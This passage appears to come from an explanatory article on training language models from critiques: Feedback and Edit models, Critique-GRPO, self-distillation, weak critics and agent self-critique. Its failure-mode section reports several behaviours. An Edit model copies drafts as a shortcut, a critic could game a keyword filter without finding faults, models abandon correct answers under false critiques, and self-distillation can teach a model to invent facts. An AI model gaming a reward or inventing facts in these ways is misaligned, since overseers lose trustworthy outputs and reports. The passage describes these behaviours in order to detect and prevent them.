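Wang and colleagues used the human comments in HelpSteer3 to train a Feedback model and the human rewrites to train an Edit model. Both started from Llama 3.3 70B. A third model writes a draft, and the Feedback model writes ten comments on it. A program drops any comments that call the draft "perfectly helpful", and the Edit model revises the draft using up to three of the remaining comments.

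With one draft per question, this raised Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B's score on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain small enough to be due to chance. With eight drafts, 16 useful comments on each and a reward model to pick the best revision, the score reached 91.0. Using a newer model to pick the revision raised it to 92.7 as of March 5, 2025, just above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 and OpenAI o1-preview's 90.4. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

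Some of that gain came from having many answers to choose from. Picking the best of 16 drafts, without comments or edits, scored 88.5. This took about as much computation as the system that scored 91.0, so the comments and edits seem to have added about 2.5 points.

The researchers also trained an Edit model without comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while a matching model with comments scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, a test of easier requests, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Comments may help mainly when a task is hard enough that the editor would otherwise miss the faults.

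People compared the full system's answers with the original model's on 44 requests. They preferred the system's answers on 16 requests and the original model's on 7, and rated the two about the same on the other 21.

### Training the task model directly

The Feedback and Edit models have to run every time someone asks a question. Developers can avoid this by training the task model to get the first draft right. Suppose it writes Note A, the doctor criticizes the furosemide entry, and the model revises it:

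- **Draft:** "Furosemide: paused."
- **Critique:** "Nobody is responsible for restarting the furosemide. He takes it for heart failure, so someone has to check his weight and kidneys this week."
- **Revision:** "Furosemide: paused. Family doctor to check weight and kidney blood tests on Thursday and restart if the kidneys have recovered."

Developers can train on these three pieces of text in several ways.

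| Method | What the model reads in training | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the revision | The patient's record | The revised note |
| Keep the critique | The record, the draft and the critique | The revised note |
| Guide exploration | The record | Whichever drafts and revisions score above average |
| Learn from a copy that read the critique | The record and its own draft so far | The next word that the copy would favor |
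| Explain the mistake | The record, the draft and a message that it contains a mistake | The critique, usually followed by the correction |

#### Imitating the revision

The simplest method trains the model on the revised note as if it had been the model's first attempt. Tayal and colleagues describe early work that did this and left out the critiques.

Wang and colleagues did the same with revisions from their Feedback and Edit system. Nemotron's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 88.4, with no critic at test time. Human critiques contributed to this gain, but how much is unclear because another model also chose the best of several revisions for each training answer.

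Song and colleagues weight each revision by how much its reward exceeds the average reward of the first drafts, because not every revision is worth imitating. Comparing revisions only with each other would fail when the critiques work well. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct about 66% of the time. When that happens, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, even if every first draft was wrong.

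#### Keeping the critique

If the model also reads the critique during training, it learns to use criticism to correct its answer. This suits products in which users comment on drafts, but it may not improve the first draft. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second answer but hardly improved the first.

#### Guiding exploration

Reinforcement learning works poorly on questions the model always gets wrong. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers are wrong, none has an above-average reward, so none becomes more likely.

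In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use critiques to overcome this problem. Their method, Critique-GRPO, has three steps.

1. The model writes several answers, and a program or another model checks and criticizes them.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model revises them using the critiques.
3. Some of the revisions, correct ones first, join the original answers for training.

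If four drafts are wrong and one revision is correct, the average reward is 0.2, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.8 and each draft gets −0.2. Training then makes the model more likely to write the revision when given the original question without the critique. It also gives extra weight to correct steps that the model would have been unlikely to write.

The content of the critique made a large difference. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When told only that its answers were wrong, it solved 7% of those questions, and adding the correct final answer didn't help. When given step-by-step critiques written by a model, it solved 55% of them.

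Critique-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight reasoning tests by about 4.5 points more than GRPO did. The paper also reports a 16.7-point gain on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when the model criticized its own answers. That test has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers.

#### Learning from a copy that read the critique

Developers can also run two copies of the task model and give the critique to only one. At each word of a draft, they compare what the two copies would write next and adjust the copy without the critique to be more like the other. The copy given the doctor's critique would be more likely to follow "Furosemide: paused" with a plan. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls its version of this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization.

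A critic can be weaker than the task model it helps train. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used critiques from smaller models to train a larger one, which improved over successive rounds. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revision based on it was correct. This is encouraging for fields where models outperform the experts who criticize them, but the filtering requires a way to tell which revisions are correct.

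*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in existing methods of this kind. Their training objective doesn't guarantee the reward will keep improving, and comparing one word at a time can miss the later effects of an early choice. For example, a note that begins its medicines section as a bare list may have no natural place for a restart plan later.

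This kind of training can also teach a model to invent facts. If the doctor's critique mentions a weight gain that isn't in the record, the copy of the model that sees the critique will write about it, and the copy that doesn't may learn to make up weights.

### Agents that learn to explain their mistakes

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported on training AI agents to write the critiques themselves. The agents handled customer service for an airline and a retailer, or shopped in a simulated online store. An expert model reviewed each step and, when one was wrong, wrote one sentence about the mistake and gave the correct action.

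The agent's training data included the mistake, followed by a message that the step was wrong. The agent learned to write a critique of the mistake and then the correct action. In the online store, a critique might be "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color". After training, the agent worked without a critic.

Across four agents and two kinds of tasks, this raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on the correct actions alone. Without one agent's 27-point gain in the online store, the average is 5.6 points.

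Agents trained only on critiques also did better than agents trained only on corrections, by 5.0 points on average. However, the critiques often implied the right action. For example, an agent that learns it should have selected the color before buying also learns what to do next.

#### What the critic has to know

The expert model could see information hidden from the agent, including the correct actions and the grading criteria. It also had detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues removed each kind of help in turn for three of the agents on the customer service tasks.

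| Agent | Both kinds of help | No hidden information | Simple instructions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 46.6% | 34.2% | 40.1% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.1% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Removing the hidden information lowered success by 7.5 percentage points on average, a relative drop of about 14%. Simplifying the instructions while keeping the hidden information lowered it by only 2.7 points. Developers who hire experts may likewise gain more from giving them the full patient record or a verified solution than from writing longer guidelines. For decisions made under uncertainty, they still have to keep the outcome from biasing the expert's verdict.

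A critic that knows the answer may give reasons that rely on information the agent couldn't have had. For the online store, the researchers told the expert model to use the hidden information to find mistakes but explain them using only what was on the agent's screen. Human experts could follow the same rule.

### When critiques go out of date

As a task model improves, it makes different mistakes. A hundred critiques about missing restart plans won't help much once every note has a plan, even if some of the plans are wrong.

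Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, compared a critic that stayed the same with one that trained alongside the task model. The critic's reward depended on how much its critique improved the next attempt:

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after revision, both between 0 and 1. Raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The formula encourages the critic to keep looking for small faults when the work is already good.

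The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B on four kinds of tasks.

| Task | No critic | Unchanging critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Web research | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On household tasks and science experiments, using the unchanging critic was worse than using no critic. But that critic also had none of the critic training, so going out of date isn't the only cause of the gap. The online shopping results are better evidence that the critic went out of date, because it seemed to work well early on and fell behind later.

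Developers who use human critiques can reserve some of the experts' time for critiquing answers from each new version of the task model. If the experts keep finding faults that the older critiques don't cover, those critiques are out of date.

### How training on critiques goes wrong

#### Obeying a wrong critique

A model that learns to follow critiques may give up a correct answer when a critique is wrong. Overall accuracy can rise even when this happens. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and revision fixes 15 wrong answers but makes 12 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, although the model abandoned a fifth of its correct answers.

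*ReCrit* (2026) separately counts the wrong answers a model corrects after criticism and the correct answers it gives up, and trains on the difference between the two counts. Qwen3.5-4B trained this way averaged 51.5% on three science tests after criticism, compared with 41.7% when trained with Critique-GRPO and 38.2% with no extra training.

Jin and colleagues found that a model can do worse with a bad critique than with none. They took critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same science question. With these critiques, the model got the question right at least once in four tries 68.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% with no critique and 77.3% with ordinary critiques.

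Developers can test for this by giving the task model false critiques of correct answers. For example, they could tell it to delete the restart plan from Note B because the patient has recovered. A good model should keep the plan and explain why.

#### Copying the draft

After its first stage of training, the Edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy the draft as a shortcut. Human editors keep most of a draft's words, so a model that copies everything predicts most of the edited text correctly.

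They stopped the exact copying by training a reward model to score good human edits above both unchanged drafts and edits that ignored the comments, then using it for reinforcement learning. A program can find exact copies, but someone has to read the revisions to find those that change a few words without fixing the fault.

#### Expert-sounding critiques that find nothing

Many of the Feedback model's comments described an answer's quality without suggesting improvements. To find more useful ones, the researchers generated extra comments and ranked them by how many words such as "however" and "lack" they contained. This works as a rough filter, but a critic could learn to use those words without finding faults.

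A model's answer can improve after revision even when the critique is useless, because the model gets a second try. In a test of following precise instructions, Jin and colleagues' model succeeded at least once in four tries 72.3% of the time without revising, 84.6% with ordinary critiques, and 81.6% with the worst critiques. Developers therefore need a comparison in which the model revises its draft without a critique.

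They can also give the task model a critique of a different patient's note. If the revision is as good as the one made with the original critique, the original probably contained nothing specific to the note. Planted faults test the critic itself, because a critic that misses the fault has failed even if its critique sounds expert.

### Which results used human critiques

Saunders and colleagues' critic and the Feedback model both learned directly from critiques that people wrote. CriticGPT learned mainly from people's rankings of critiques. Models wrote most of those critiques, though people also planted the bugs and described them. Models or simple programs wrote the critiques used in Critique-GRPO, the work on weak critics, the work on agents, and the comparison of unchanging critics.

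The human critics were paid annotators and contractors, some with degrees or programming experience, rather than senior specialists. The methods that train the task model directly also tend to need new critiques as it changes, and a senior doctor can't write these in seconds as a model can. Developers could use less of the doctor's time by training a critic on fewer of her critiques, having it critique each new version of the task model, and asking her to check a sample of its critiques for invented and missed faults.
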